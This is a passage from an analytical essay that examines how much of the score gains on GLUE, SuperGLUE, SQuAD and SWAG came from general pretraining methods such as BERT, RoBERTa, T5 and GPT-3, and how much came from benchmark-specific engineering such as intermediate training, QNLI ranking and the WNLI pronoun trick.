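Liu and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of next-sentence prediction. When they retrained the smaller BERT with it, the model got an F1 of 78.7 on SQuAD 2.0 and an accuracy of 84.0 on MNLI. Without it, and with each input taken from a single document, the model got 79.7 and 84.7.

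They suggest that Devlin and colleagues may have dropped the exercise but kept its input format, in which half the inputs join two unrelated stretches of text. A network trained that way sees shorter continuous passages with no compensating benefit. Short passages seem to hurt performance, since inputs of just two sentences lowered the SQuAD 2.0 score to 76.2.

If Liu and colleagues are right, question answering and inference influenced the design of a general pretrained network, but the addition they prompted, next-sentence prediction, did not improve the scores. Two-way reading, which Devlin and colleagues also justified partly by question answering, helped a great deal.

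### Network size and the masked-word loss

Devlin and colleagues also trained BERT in six sizes and recorded how well each filled in blanks in text held back from training. They reported this as perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σᵢ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the network gave to the correct word in blank *i*, and *N* is the number of blanks. A perplexity of 4 means that the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. The table gives four of the six sizes.

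| Layers | Numbers per vector | Perplexity | MNLI | MRPC | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 768 | 5.84 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 88.4 |
| 6 | 768 | 4.68 | 81.9 | 84.8 | 91.3 |
| 12 | 768 | 3.99 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 92.9 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 3.23 | 86.6 | 87.8 | 93.7 |

Across all six sizes, accuracy on every task rises as perplexity falls. This supports the general-method account because developers can calculate perplexity without a benchmark. A developer unaware of MNLI could have picked the 24-layer network because it filled in blanks best, and would also have got the highest MNLI score. Benchmark-specific engineering has no such link to perplexity. BERT's extra training on TriviaQA, for example, came after pretraining, so it could not have changed the pretrained network's perplexity.

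Devlin and colleagues believed they were the first to demonstrate convincingly that very large networks also help on very small tasks, given enough pretraining. The MRPC column is the most striking because the task has only about 3,600 labelled pairs, and a network with 340 million parameters might be expected to memorise them and learn little else.

The link between perplexity and accuracy is less reliable when something other than the network's size changes. Liu and colleagues trained the 12-layer network with different batch sizes (the number of texts it processes between parameter updates). Increasing the batch size from 256 to about 8,000 lowered perplexity from 3.99 to 3.77, but MNLI accuracy barely changed (84.7% and 84.6%).

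The T5 paper compared several ways to use four times as much computation. Making the network four times larger raised the SuperGLUE score by 6.7 points and the GLUE score by 2.6. Combining the answers of four separately trained networks, a common leaderboard tactic, raised them by only 0.4 and 1.5.

T5 came in five sizes that shared one recipe. On SuperGLUE's hidden test set, the version with 60 million parameters scored 63.3, the 220-million version scored 76.2 and the 11-billion version scored 88.9. The researchers also tested their improvements to the recipe separately from scale. These improvements, which included some training on benchmark tasks before fine-tuning, added 1.7 points on SuperGLUE at 220 million parameters, compared with 12.7 from scaling to 11 billion.

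### Training BERT for longer

RoBERTa is close to a controlled experiment on training. Liu and colleagues kept the larger BERT's architecture and fill-in-the-blank training task, dropped next-sentence prediction, and trained with bigger batches and longer inputs. They then added text and training time in stages.

| System | Pretraining text | Updates | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
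| BERT | books and Wikipedia | 1,000,000 small | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| RoBERTa | books and Wikipedia | 100,000 large | 87.3 | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa | ten times as much | 100,000 large | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| RoBERTa | ten times as much | 500,000 large | 89.4 | 90.2 |

RoBERTa gained 7.6 points over BERT on SQuAD 2.0, and 5.5 of those came without any new text. In that step, RoBERTa processed about three times as many inputs as BERT, and nearly all of BERT's inputs were shorter, so the 5.5 points combine the effects of better settings and much more computation. Using ten times as much text then added 0.4 points, and training five times as long added 1.7. Liu and colleagues concluded that BERT had been significantly undertrained.

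Their results also help explain XLNet's lead over BERT. At the smaller model size, with the same text and the same number of updates, BERT scored 76.3 F1 on SQuAD 2.0 and XLNet scored 81.3. Liu and colleagues reached 79.7 with BERT's own pretraining objective, so training BERT more carefully removes about two-thirds of the lead. On MNLI it removes only about a quarter (84.3 for BERT, 84.7 for their version, 85.8 for XLNet). XLNet's new objective probably had some advantage at this size, but comparing XLNet with the published BERT makes that advantage look bigger than it was.

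These gains did not require leaderboard tactics. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned single models on one GLUE task at a time, using only that task's labels, RoBERTa beat BERT on all eight tasks that had a BERT score. On RTE, which has little training data, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 86.6%.

### How much depends on the benchmarks' labels

GLUE comes with about 950,000 labelled examples, and Nangia and Bowman's experiment with smaller training sets measures how much BERT relied on them.

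| Maximum examples per task | GLUE score | MNLI | QNLI | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 80.5 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 94.9 | 60.5 |
| 5,000 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 89.2 | 92.0 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 | 70.7 | 66.5 | 86.6 | 90.4 | 49.0 |
| 500 | 68.5 | 61.8 | 85.7 | 88.1 | 37.2 |

Capping each task at 5,000 examples removed about 96% of GLUE's labels and lowered BERT's score by 4.7 points, but BERT still scored 3 points higher than GPT trained on all the labels. Even with 500 examples per task, BERT scored 2 points higher than the ELMo-based model that GLUE's builders had trained separately on each full dataset. Better pretraining can evidently make up for a very large number of missing labels.

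The effect varies by task. With 500 examples instead of the full dataset, MNLI accuracy fell by 25 points, but QNLI accuracy fell by only 7. Nangia and Bowman suggest that QNLI held up partly because its text comes from Wikipedia, like most of BERT's pretraining text. WNLI accuracy stayed at 65.1 throughout, the score for always giving the more common answer. BERT had learned nothing on WNLI even with the full dataset, so including that task makes the fall in the average slightly smaller.

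GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT, is a more extreme test. It has 175 billion parameters, over 500 times as many as the larger BERT. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested it on SuperGLUE without fine-tuning. For each task, the input contained 32 worked examples followed by the test item. The BERT system in the table had been trained on all of SuperGLUE's roughly 125,000 labelled examples.

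| SuperGLUE task | BERT, fine-tuned | GPT-3, 32 examples | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 77.4 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| CB (accuracy) | 83.6 | 75.6 | 96.9 |
| COPA | 70.6 | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| MultiRC (F1) | 70.0 | 75.4 | 88.2 |
| ReCoRD (F1) | 72.0 | 91.1 | 93.3 |
| RTE | 71.7 | 69.0 | 92.5 |
| WiC | 69.6 | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| WSC | 64.6 | 80.1 | 93.8 |
| Average | 69.0 | 71.8 | 89.0 |

GPT-3 came close to the best fine-tuned system on COPA and ReCoRD. On WiC it did no better than guessing, even after the researchers tried several other phrasings. On RTE, only the largest version of GPT-3 did convincingly better than chance. WiC, RTE and CB all require comparing two pieces of text, and the researchers identified such comparisons as a general weakness of GPT-3. On SQuAD 2.0, GPT-3 scored an F1 of 69.8 with examples in the input, well above the 48.9 for always abstaining but almost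 20 points below the human baseline.

GPT-3, pretrained on an enormous scale and given almost no labels, roughly matched fine-tuned BERT on SuperGLUE and remained 18 points below the human baseline. The systems that reached that baseline in early 2021 were far smaller than GPT-3 but were fine-tuned on labeled data.

Even GPT-3's score was not fully independent of the benchmark, since the researchers adjusted the wording of at least one task. Web text can also contain test items, and they flagged this as a possible problem for PIQA, another test in the same paper. "Few-shot" comparisons can use more benchmark material than the name suggests. *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020), which argues that small models can also learn from few examples, compared a method called PET with GPT-3 on SuperGLUE. PET used 32 labelled examples per task, plus up to 20,000 training-set examples with their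 labels removed.

Labels are important, and some benchmarks supply them, which complicates the claim that benchmarks only measure progress. SQuAD gave researchers a large training set they would otherwise have lacked, as well as a test. Most of GLUE's labels came from existing datasets and would have been available without it.

### How researchers chose between methods

An ablation can show why a finished model scores well, but not why researchers built it. Removing two-way reading from BERT would lower its SQuAD score by the same 10 points whether Devlin and colleagues chose that design to do well on SQuAD or out of curiosity about language.

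Perplexity can rank models trained on the same pretraining objective, but it can't show which objective is better, because predicting a missing word from the words on both sides is easier than predicting it from only the words before it. Developers needed another test to choose between objectives. In these experiments, Devlin and colleagues used GLUE tasks and SQuAD, while the T5 researchers used GLUE, SuperGLUE, SQuAD, three translation tasks and one summarisation task.

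How much the pretraining exercise mattered depended on the benchmark. In the T5 paper's experiments, filling in blanks, as BERT does, beat predicting what comes next by 2.3 points on GLUE, 2.7 on SQuAD and 4.6 on SuperGLUE. On translation and summarisation, the two exercises were within 0.3 points, though the pretraining text was all English, which limited what any exercise could do for translation. If researchers had judged pretraining by translation and summarisation, they would have had little reason to prefer BERT's exercise, so the popularity of GLUE, SQuAD and SuperGLUE could have affected which general method spread.

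As a counterexample, OpenAI kept left-to-right prediction for GPT-3 in 2020, although that objective had already done worse on these benchmarks at equal size in both BERT's and T5's ablations.

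## Work aimed at the benchmarks themselves

Teams did a great deal of work tailored to particular benchmarks, and how much it contributed to the results varied widely among the four. It produced most of the rise in scores on SQuAD 1.1. On GLUE, it determined when a system first passed the human baseline, mainly through one dataset with 146 test items. It contributed less on SuperGLUE, and on SQuAD 2.0 a system with almost no such work passed the human F1 score.

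### Networks built for SQuAD 1.1

SQuAD 1.1 is the clearest case of a benchmark driving progress. Before BERT, the best F1 score rose from 51.0 to 91.7. Most of the systems behind that rise were networks designed for SQuAD's span-finding format.

BiDAF, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published in late 2016, is typical. It first reads the question and the paragraph separately. It then calculates a similarity score *s*ᵢⱼ for every paragraph word *i* and question word *j*, and turns the scores into weights:

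*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ)

Each paragraph word thus gets its own weighted summary of the question. In the item about rain, the network can learn to connect "gravity" in the paragraph with "causes" and "fall" in the question. BiDAF also identifies which paragraph words best match any part of the question. Further layers then predict the start and end of the answer.

Later teams varied this design. Microsoft's R-Net (2017) also compared the paragraph with itself, so that a clue in one sentence could help the network judge a candidate answer in another. QANet (2018), from Google and Carnegie Mellon, replaced the recurrent layers, which process words one at a time, with layers that process them in parallel. This made training much faster, and the team used the time saved to train on additional examples, which it made by paraphrasing SQuAD's paragraphs through machine translation into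 another language and back.

Pretraining also contributed to this rise. When Peters and colleagues added ELMo's pretrained features to an improved version of BiDAF, its F1 went from 81.1 to 85.8.

These networks only partly fit the definition of benchmark-specific engineering, because teams could train them on any dataset with the same format and BERT kept one of their central ideas. BERT receives the question and the paragraph as a single input, so its layers compare every question word with every paragraph word. Devlin and colleagues noted that this combines reading the texts and comparing them, which earlier systems did in separate stages. After BERT, teams could top the leaderboard without a separate comparison stage, and most of two years' design work became unnecessary.

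### Verifiers and machine-written questions for SQuAD 2.0

SQuAD 2.0 added unanswerable questions, which exposed a new weakness to work on. During 2018, teams raised the best F1 score among systems without BERT from 66 to 78.0.

One common addition was a verifier, which checked whether the text supported the main network's proposed span as an answer to the question. If it did not, the system abstained. Other teams produced more training data. Google researchers had one model write questions for answers chosen from Wikipedia and a second model answer them. They kept only the questions for which the second model returned the chosen answer.

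A verifier added 0.8 points of F1 to a strong pretrained network on the leaderboard of July 2019, which Liu and colleagues reproduce in part. XLNet scored 89.1, and XLNet with a verifier called SG-Net scored 89.9. Both entries had also trained on other question-answering datasets.

RoBERTa scored an F1 of 89.8 on the same leaderboard with no outside question-answering data and no separate verifier. Liu and colleagues added only a small classifier, trained together with the span predictor, that predicts whether a question has an answer. A better pretrained network was therefore enough to pass the human F1. Verifiers and extra data may have made this happen some months sooner.

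### Training on a related task first

Much of the targeted work on GLUE and SuperGLUE concerned tasks with few training examples. In *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018) proposed training a pretrained model on a large labelled dataset before fine-tuning it on the target task, which later papers call intermediate training. RTE's training set is too small to teach a model much about entailment, but it may be enough to adapt one that has already learned entailment from a large dataset such as MNLI.

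Phang and colleagues tried four intermediate tasks on BERT: MNLI, SNLI (another inference dataset), the Quora question pairs, and an artificial task. For the artificial task, a program swapped two to four pairs of words in half of a set of sentences from books, and BERT had to identify the altered sentences. The table shows scores on the development sets.

| Intermediate task | GLUE | RTE | CoLA |
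|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80.8 | 70.0 | 62.1 |
| MNLI | 82.4 | 83.4 | 59.8 |
| SNLI | 81.4 | 80.1 | 57.0 |
| QQP | 80.9 | 74.7 | 56.8 |
| altered sentences | 77.4 | 59.6 | 52.4 |

MNLI was the most helpful intermediate task, though it improved almost nothing but RTE. Every intermediate task made BERT worse at CoLA, the grammar task. For their leaderboard entry, Phang and colleagues therefore chose the best intermediate task for each target task, or none. The GLUE score rose from 80.4 to 81.8. RTE rose from 70.1 to 80.1, which accounted for 1.1 of the 1.4 points gained.

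Wang and colleagues used the same method for BERT++, the strongest system in the SuperGLUE paper. For COPA, they first trained it on SWAG, a multiple-choice test about what happens next in a described scene.

| SuperGLUE task | Intermediate task | BERT | BERT++ | Gain in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | MNLI | 77.4 | 79.0 | 0.2 |
| CB | MNLI | 79.7 | 87.6 | 1.0 |
| COPA | SWAG | 70.6 | 73.8 | 0.4 |
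| RTE | MNLI | 71.6 | 79.0 | 0.9 |
| other four | none | – | – | 0 |

The overall score rose from 69.0 to 71.5, and about three-quarters of that 2.5-point gain came from CB and RTE, the two inference tasks. Each CB score is the average of accuracy and F1. The paper's text gives the gain on COPA as 8 points, but only the 3.2 points in its results table is consistent with the overall gain.

### Training on all the tasks at once

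Microsoft's MT-DNN used the same kind of transfer in a different way. *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) describes how its developers started with BERT and added a separate output layer for each task. They trained the shared network on a mixture of training examples from all the GLUE tasks, then fine-tuned a copy for each task. This raised the GLUE score from 80.5 to 82.7 and accuracy on RTE from 70.1 to 81.4.

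Two months later, the same team improved it by distillation in *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding* (2019). For each of four tasks, they trained three networks and averaged the probabilities the networks assigned to each label. They then trained a single new network to reproduce both the averages and the correct labels. An averaged probability carries more information than a label because it shows which examples are borderline. RTE accuracy rose again, to 85.1, and the GLUE score rose to 83.7.

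The MT-DNN entry that led the table in May 2019 has the same RTE score and an average of 83.9. Compared with BERT, RTE contributed

(85.1 − 70.1) ÷ 9 = 1.7 points

of a total gain of 3.4. Half of seven months' progress on GLUE after BERT thus came from one dataset with 2,500 training examples.

The argument for calling this a general technique rather than benchmark-specific engineering is that it also works outside GLUE. MT-DNN's developers tested it on SNLI and on SciTail, an inference dataset built from science questions, neither of which had been in the training mixture. They used the smaller BERT and varied the number of labelled examples.

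| Dataset | Labelled examples | BERT | MT-DNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail | 23 | 51.2 | 81.9 |
| SciTail | 235 | 82.2 | 88.3 |
| SciTail | 23,596 | 94.3 | 95.7 |
| SNLI | 549 | 52.5 | 82.1 |
| SNLI | 5,493 | 78.1 | 85.2 |
| SNLI | 549,367 | 91.0 | 91.5 |

With 23 training examples from SciTail, BERT did little better than guessing, while MT-DNN was right four times out of five. This was a large and useful gain on a dataset nobody had targeted. Bowman's slides, *Task-Independent Language Understanding*, also cite gains of 4 to 8 points on commonsense tests from training first on a dataset about social situations.

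It could be called specific because SciTail and SNLI are also inference tasks, so the experiment shows transfer from inference to inference. According to the same slides, most intermediate tasks, including most of the GLUE tasks, harm performance, especially with BERT. Researchers therefore have to find the right pairing of tasks, and Phang and colleagues found theirs by comparing scores on GLUE's development sets. MNLI is also part of GLUE, so the benchmark included the best known source of extra training for one of its hardest tasks.

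The method is better described as general, since any engineer with little data would try training on a large related dataset. But how much it raised a leaderboard score depended on the benchmark. GLUE weighted its tasks equally, so 15 points on a small inference dataset counted as much as 15 points on a large one. The method would have looked minor on a benchmark with no small inference task.

Better pretraining later produced about the same gain on RTE without any transfer, but Liu and colleagues still started from an MNLI model for RoBERTa's leaderboard entry because it helped.

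T5's developers went furthest in using the benchmarks' data. They mixed the training sets of GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD, along with other labelled tasks, into pretraining. In their test with a 220-million-parameter model, this made no useful difference after fine-tuning. The SuperGLUE score was 71.0 with the mixture and 71.4 without it, so this step probably contributed little to T5's lead over earlier systems. They adopted it partly because it let them follow the benchmark scores during pretraining.

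### Ranking answers and combining networks

Because QNLI's builders made it from SQuAD, one question can occur with several sentences from the same paragraph, only one of which contains the answer. BERT classifies each pair in isolation. MT-DNN's developers instead gave every candidate sentence *A* for a question *Q* a relevance score Rel(*Q*, *A*) and trained the network to make

exp(Rel(*Q*, *A*⁺)) ÷ Σ exp(Rel(*Q*, *A*))

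as large as possible, where *A*⁺ is the correct sentence and the sum runs over all the candidates. The system then marks the candidate with the highest score as the answer and the rest as wrong. It no longer has to decide whether a sentence is good enough, only which one is best.

On the development set of the original QNLI, this change alone raised accuracy from 90.5% to 96.1%. GLUE's maintainers replaced the dataset in January 2019, but leading teams kept ranking, in part by looking up rival candidates in the training data. Liu and colleagues wrote that ranking "significantly simplifies the task" and makes the scores incomparable with BERT's, but they used it for their own entry. RoBERTa scored 98.9 on the test set with ranking and 94.7 on the development set without it, a difference that adds about half a point to the GLUE average.

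This is clearly benchmark-specific engineering, because it exploits how the dataset was put together. The crowdworkers who provided the human baseline had judged each pair separately. SuperGLUE's rules later barred systems that share information across test examples, which would exclude ranking one test item against another.

Ensembling works on any test, but leaderboards make it unusually attractive, since few people would run several large networks to gain a point in ordinary use. Liu and colleagues combined five to seven networks for each GLUE task. MT-DNN's developers published development-set scores for one network and for an ensemble of three, which scored about 1.4 points higher on average over eight tasks. That probably slightly overstates the gain, because they had picked the three from six by their development-set scores.

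### The WNLI case

WNLI is the smallest GLUE task and had the largest effect on when a system passed the human baseline. In one item, the premise is "The cookstove was warming the kitchen, and the lamplight made it seem even warmer", and the hypothesis is "The lamplight made the cookstove seem even warmer." A system has to work out that "it" refers to the kitchen and answer "not entailed".

For more than a year, nobody made progress on WNLI, GLUE's Winograd schema task. Sentences from its tiny training set often recur in the development set with a different noun and the opposite label, so a network that memorises the training pairs can do worse than chance. GPT scored 53.4%. Always giving the more common answer scores 65.1% (95 of the 146 test items), and BERT's developers and many others submitted that. Several teams blamed the dataset. Nangia and Bowman objected that people scored 95.9%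 on it and that the task exposed a real weakness in the models.

Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, were the first to report a better score. They undid GLUE's entailment format with a program that compares the two sentences to find the pronoun, blanks it out, and collects the other nouns as rival candidates. BERT then estimates how probable each candidate is as a filler for the blank, as it did in pretraining. If the noun in the hypothesis is the most probable, the answer is "entailed".

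The new format did almost nothing by itself, and they needed further training data on pronouns. One source was an older collection of easier pronoun puzzles, with 1,322 training sentences. They generated the other from Wikipedia by finding sentences in which a noun occurs twice and blanking out the second occurrence. This yielded about 130 million examples, of which they used 2.4 million. In training they minimised

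*L* = −log P(*c*₁) + α · max(0, log P(*c*₂) − log P(*c*₁) + β),

where *c*₁ is the correct candidate and *c*₂ a wrong one. The second term penalises the network unless the correct candidate is ahead by a margin β, and α sets how much that counts.

| System | WNLI accuracy |
|---|---|
| most common answer | 65.1 |
| BERT, new format only | 65.8 |
| with generated Wikipedia examples | 71.2 |
| with the older pronoun puzzles | 71.9 |
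| with both | 74.7 |

The step from 65.1 to 65.8 is a single test item.

In *A Hybrid Neural Network Model for Commonsense Reasoning* (July 2019), He, Liu and colleagues added a second method of scoring candidates, which compares the network's vector for the pronoun with its vector for each noun. They averaged this score with the fill-in-the-blank probability, trained only on the older pronoun puzzles, and reached 83.6% accuracy. To boost the leaderboard score further, they saved the network's predictions at six points in training and took a majority vote. This raised accuracy to 89.0%, a gain of eight test items.

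XLNet's entry then scored 90.4 on WNLI. Wang and colleagues credit the recent progress on this task to heuristically generated data. That explains only part of it, because He and colleagues had used no such data, and RoBERTa reached 89.0 with only the pronoun data supplied with the benchmark. These systems share the pronoun format and a training loss that ranks the right noun above the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues say they took their WNLI loss from Kocijan and colleagues.

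The effect on the GLUE average is easy to calculate:

(90.4 − 65.1) ÷ 9 = 2.8 points

XLNet scored 88.4 on GLUE, 1.3 points above the human baseline of 87.1. If its WNLI score had stayed at 65.1, its GLUE score would have been 85.6. The 2.8-point difference comes from 37 more correct answers on WNLI, and XLNet would have scored below the human baseline with 18 fewer correct answers.

The picture changes if WNLI is left out for people as well as machines.

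| | All nine tasks | WNLI held at 65.1 for systems | Without WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 87.1 | 87.1 | 85.9 |
| MT-DNN, May 2019 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.2 |
| MT-DNN, July 2019 | 87.6 | 84.9 | 87.4 |
| XLNet, July 2019 | 88.4 | 85.6 | 88.2 |

On the other eight tasks, MT-DNN was already 0.3 points ahead of people in May. That lead is too small to rely on, because the human QNLI score comes from the original test set and MT-DNN's from the revised one. BERT scored 1.6 points higher on the revised set than on the original. If people had gained as much, their eight-task average would be 86.1, almost level with MT-DNN's. The ranking method for QNLI also helped MT-DNN.

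XLNet's average lead of more than 2 points across the eight tasks is more reliable. It comes from CoLA, MRPC, QQP and QNLI, the four tasks on which XLNet beat the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were still ahead on the other four, by 7 points on RTE and by 1 to 2 points on the other three.

WNLI thus held the average down while general methods caught up on the other tasks, until a few months of targeted work raised WNLI scores. The clearest example is MT-DNN, whose score rose by 3.7 points between May and July, with 2.7 of those points coming from WNLI. The crossing of 87.1 therefore came from fixing performance on one small task, not from a sudden advance in general language ability.

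The repair had some value outside GLUE. Kocijan and colleagues tested their system on 273 of the original Winograd puzzles, where the extra training raised BERT's accuracy from 61.9% to 72.5%. But these are the same kind of puzzle, and nothing suggests that the training made the networks better at anything else in the benchmark.

### How much of each rise the targeted work explains

Liu and colleagues' development scores allow a rough estimate of how much of the 7.9-point GLUE gap between BERT and XLNet came from ensembles, multi-task training and QNLI ranking. The scores exclude all three because they are for single networks, each fine-tuned only on one task's labels. In that setting, XLNet's gains over BERT total 27.1 points across eight tasks, or 3.0 points of a nine-task average.

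| Source of the gain from BERT to XLNet | Points |
|---|---|
| better pretrained network | 3.0 |
| WNLI | 2.8 |
| ensembles, multi-task training and QNLI ranking | 2.1 |
| Total | 7.9 |

The last source is the remainder, so it also includes any difference between development and test sets. Targeted work, broadly defined, explains up to 4.9 points, or about 60% of the rise after BERT. If only WNLI and QNLI ranking count as benchmark-specific, the figure is closer to 3.3 points, or 40%. Even the broader figure is only about a quarter of the rise from GLUE's launch, when the best score was 70.0, because BERT had gained so much with one plain network per task.

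On SuperGLUE, the best fine-tuned system in OpenAI's GPT-3 comparison scored 20 points more than BERT. Intermediate training added 2.5 points in BERT++. The Winograd task accounts for another 3.7 points if all progress on it is credited to work aimed at the benchmark. That probably credits such work with too much, since GPT-3 closed about half the gap on that task with 32 examples and no fine-tuning. Work aimed at the benchmark therefore explains at most about 6 of the 20 points. Scaling T5 from 220 million to 11 billion parameters gained twice that.

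On SQuAD 2.0, systems without BERT gained about 12 F1 points during 2018, largely through work on reading comprehension and unanswerable questions. RoBERTa later scored another 12 points higher with hardly any such work. The one verifier whose effect is visible on the leaderboard added 0.8 points.

On SQuAD 1.1, 40.7 of the 42.2 points between the first published model and BERT's best entry came before BERT. Only 4.7 of those points, from adding ELMo, have been attributed to pretraining in a published comparison, so networks designed for the task could account for up to 36. The first model used logistic regression, so any competent neural network would have gained some of those 36 points, and the attention methods that SQuAD teams refined came from machine translation. Even so, systems reached the human baseline on this benchmark through targeted work, before general pretraining took over.

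## Comparisons over time and with other tasks

Scores rose mostly when a new method appeared, rather than when a new benchmark was released. When BERT appeared, scores rose on a dataset that had been public for thirteen years as well as on datasets a few months old. On SWAG, a benchmark from August 2018, about two-thirds of the gain came from a pretrained network released two months before SWAG. GLUE may still have influenced which kind of pretraining became popular, because its format suited BERT much better than an earlier standard test did, but the evidence for that is weaker.

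### The order of events

| Date | Datasets and benchmarks | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2013 | MRPC (2005), RTE (from 2006), SST (2013) | pretrained word vectors |
| 2015 | SNLI | semi-supervised sequence learning |
| 2016 | SQuAD 1.1 | context2vec |
| 2017 | MNLI | Transformer |
| January 2018 | | ULMFiT |
| February 2018 | | ELMo |
| April 2018 | GLUE | |
| June 2018 | SQuAD 2.0 | GPT |
| August 2018 | SWAG | |
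| October 2018 | | BERT |
| May 2019 | SuperGLUE, HellaSwag | |

The method of pretraining a network and then fine-tuning it dates from 2015, when Andrew Dai and Quoc Le used it in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*. Devlin and colleagues cite that paper as a forerunner of BERT. Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder's ULMFiT applied the method to text classification three months before GLUE appeared. GPT applied it to the Transformer, a network that Google researchers had introduced for translation. OpenAI released GPT less than two months after GLUE appeared, so GLUE may have affected which scores OpenAI reported, but it can hardly have prompted GPT's design.

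BERT came six months after GLUE, so GLUE had more time to influence it. But BERT's distinctive parts also had precedents. Devlin and colleagues trace the fill-in-the-blank exercise to the cloze test, which Wilson Taylor proposed in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. A 2016 system called context2vec had already learned to predict a word from the text on both sides, and several teams had trained networks to pick out or generate the next sentence.

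Devlin and colleagues also point to computer vision, where developers often pretrained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuned it for another task. ImageNet was a famous benchmark, so the method of pretraining and then fine-tuning may have come partly from a benchmark for images.

These dates rule out GLUE as the origin of pretraining and fine-tuning, but not SQuAD or SNLI, which were public well before ULMFiT, ELMo and GPT. The existence of all the parts also doesn't explain why somebody combined them in 2018 and not in 2016. The Transformer's arrival in 2017 probably explains more of that timing than any benchmark does.

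### Old datasets with new scores

GLUE allows a natural comparison because Wang and colleagues built it from datasets of very different ages. If publishing a benchmark leads to progress on it, scores should have risen long before 2018 on the old datasets and afterwards on the new ones. If methods matter more, scores on all the datasets should have risen together. The scores below are from Devlin and colleagues.

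| Task | Public since | Best before GPT | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (F1) | 2005 | 86.0 | 82.3 | 89.3 |
| RTE | 2006 | 61.7 | 56.0 | 70.1 |
| SST-2 | 2013 | 93.2 | 91.3 | 94.9 |
| STS-B | 2017 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 86.5 |
| QQP (F1) | 2017 | 66.1 | 70.3 | 72.1 |
| MNLI | 2017 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| CoLA | 2018 | 35.0 | 45.4 | 60.5 |
| QNLI | 2018 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 92.7 |

BERT raised scores on old and new datasets alike. RTE is the most striking case. Its first examples had been public for twelve years, yet the systems Wang and colleagues tested for GLUE's launch scored between 50 and 59, when guessing would score about 50. BERT scored 70.1, and by July 2019 the best system scored 86.3.

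MRPC's scores look high from the start, but they are less impressive than they seem. About 68% of its sentence pairs have the same meaning, so a program that always answers "same meaning" has a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 1, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.68 × 1 ÷ (0.68 + 1) ≈ 0.81.

After the data had been public for thirteen years, the best score was 5 points above that floor. BERT raised it by another 3.3 points with the same small output layer it used for the other classification tasks.

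GPT scored below the earlier best on the three oldest datasets and on STS-B, and above it on the other four. Researchers had had years to find good methods for MRPC and SST, but hardly anyone had worked on CoLA or QNLI, so the earlier scores on those two datasets were easy to beat. This also helps explain why BERT made its largest gains on them. Work on specific datasets clearly made a difference, since it kept specialised systems ahead of a general one until BERT.

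GLUE's version of RTE merges data from four of the annual RTE competitions and reduces three labels to two, so 61.7 is not necessarily the best that twelve years of work could produce on the original data. GLUE had also made RTE count for a ninth of a prominent score only six months before BERT, so RTE received new attention at almost the same time as a new method. The jump to 70.1 came from BERT's standard recipe, but some of the later rise came from teams looking for ways to improve on RTE in particular.

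### SWAG and HellaSwag

SWAG separates method from target more cleanly because it was new when BERT arrived. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built it to test common sense about everyday situations. A system reads a video caption and the start of the next one, then chooses among four endings. One item gives the start "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She". The right ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, and one wrong ending is that she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

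The real captions supply the right endings. For the wrong ones, Zellers and colleagues used a language model to write 1,023 candidates per item and then picked hard ones by a procedure they call adversarial filtering:

1. Split the items at random into a training part and a test part.
2. On the training part, train classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones by style alone, such as length and word choice.
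3. In the test part, replace generated endings that the classifiers easily recognise with ones that fool them.
4. Repeat with a new split until the classifiers do little better than chance.

Crowdworkers then checked the results. The finished dataset has 113,000 questions. People scored 88% on a sample of 100 questions, and the best system, which used ELMo, scored 59.2%.

BERT scored 86.3% about two months later. GPT scored 78.0%, and OpenAI had released GPT before SWAG existed. Its share of the gain is

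(78.0 − 59.2) ÷ (86.3 − 59.2) = 18.8 ÷ 27.1 ≈ 69%.

GPT came before SWAG and cannot have been designed for it, so at least GPT's share of the rise did not come from targeting the test. BERT's remaining 8.3 points may come partly from next-sentence prediction, which resembles SWAG's format. Devlin and colleagues published no ablation on SWAG that would settle this, and they justified next-sentence prediction with reference to other tasks.

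The speed of the rise does not mean BERT had acquired common sense. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why SWAG had been solved so quickly. BERT needed only 64 training examples to beat the ELMo system trained on the whole set, but more than 16,000 to approach human accuracy. They then retrained BERT on damaged versions of the questions.

| Input to BERT | Accuracy |
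|---|---|
| caption and endings | 86.7 |
| endings only | 74.8 |
| endings only, with the words shuffled | 60.4 |
| (random guessing) | 25.0 |

BERT still picked the right ending three times out of four without the caption, which describes the situation it was supposed to reason about. Even with the words of each ending in random order, it did better than the ELMo system did on intact questions. Fine-tuning had taught BERT to recognise the style of machine-written text, and the classifiers used in the filtering had been too weak to remove these stylistic clues. When Zellers and colleagues reran the filtering with BERT as the classifier, its accuracy on SWAG's generated endings never fell below about 75%.

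HellaSwag rebuilt SWAG using wrong endings that GPT generated and BERT filtered, and added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. People scored 95.6% on it and BERT scored 47.3%. A BERT model fine-tuned on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag.

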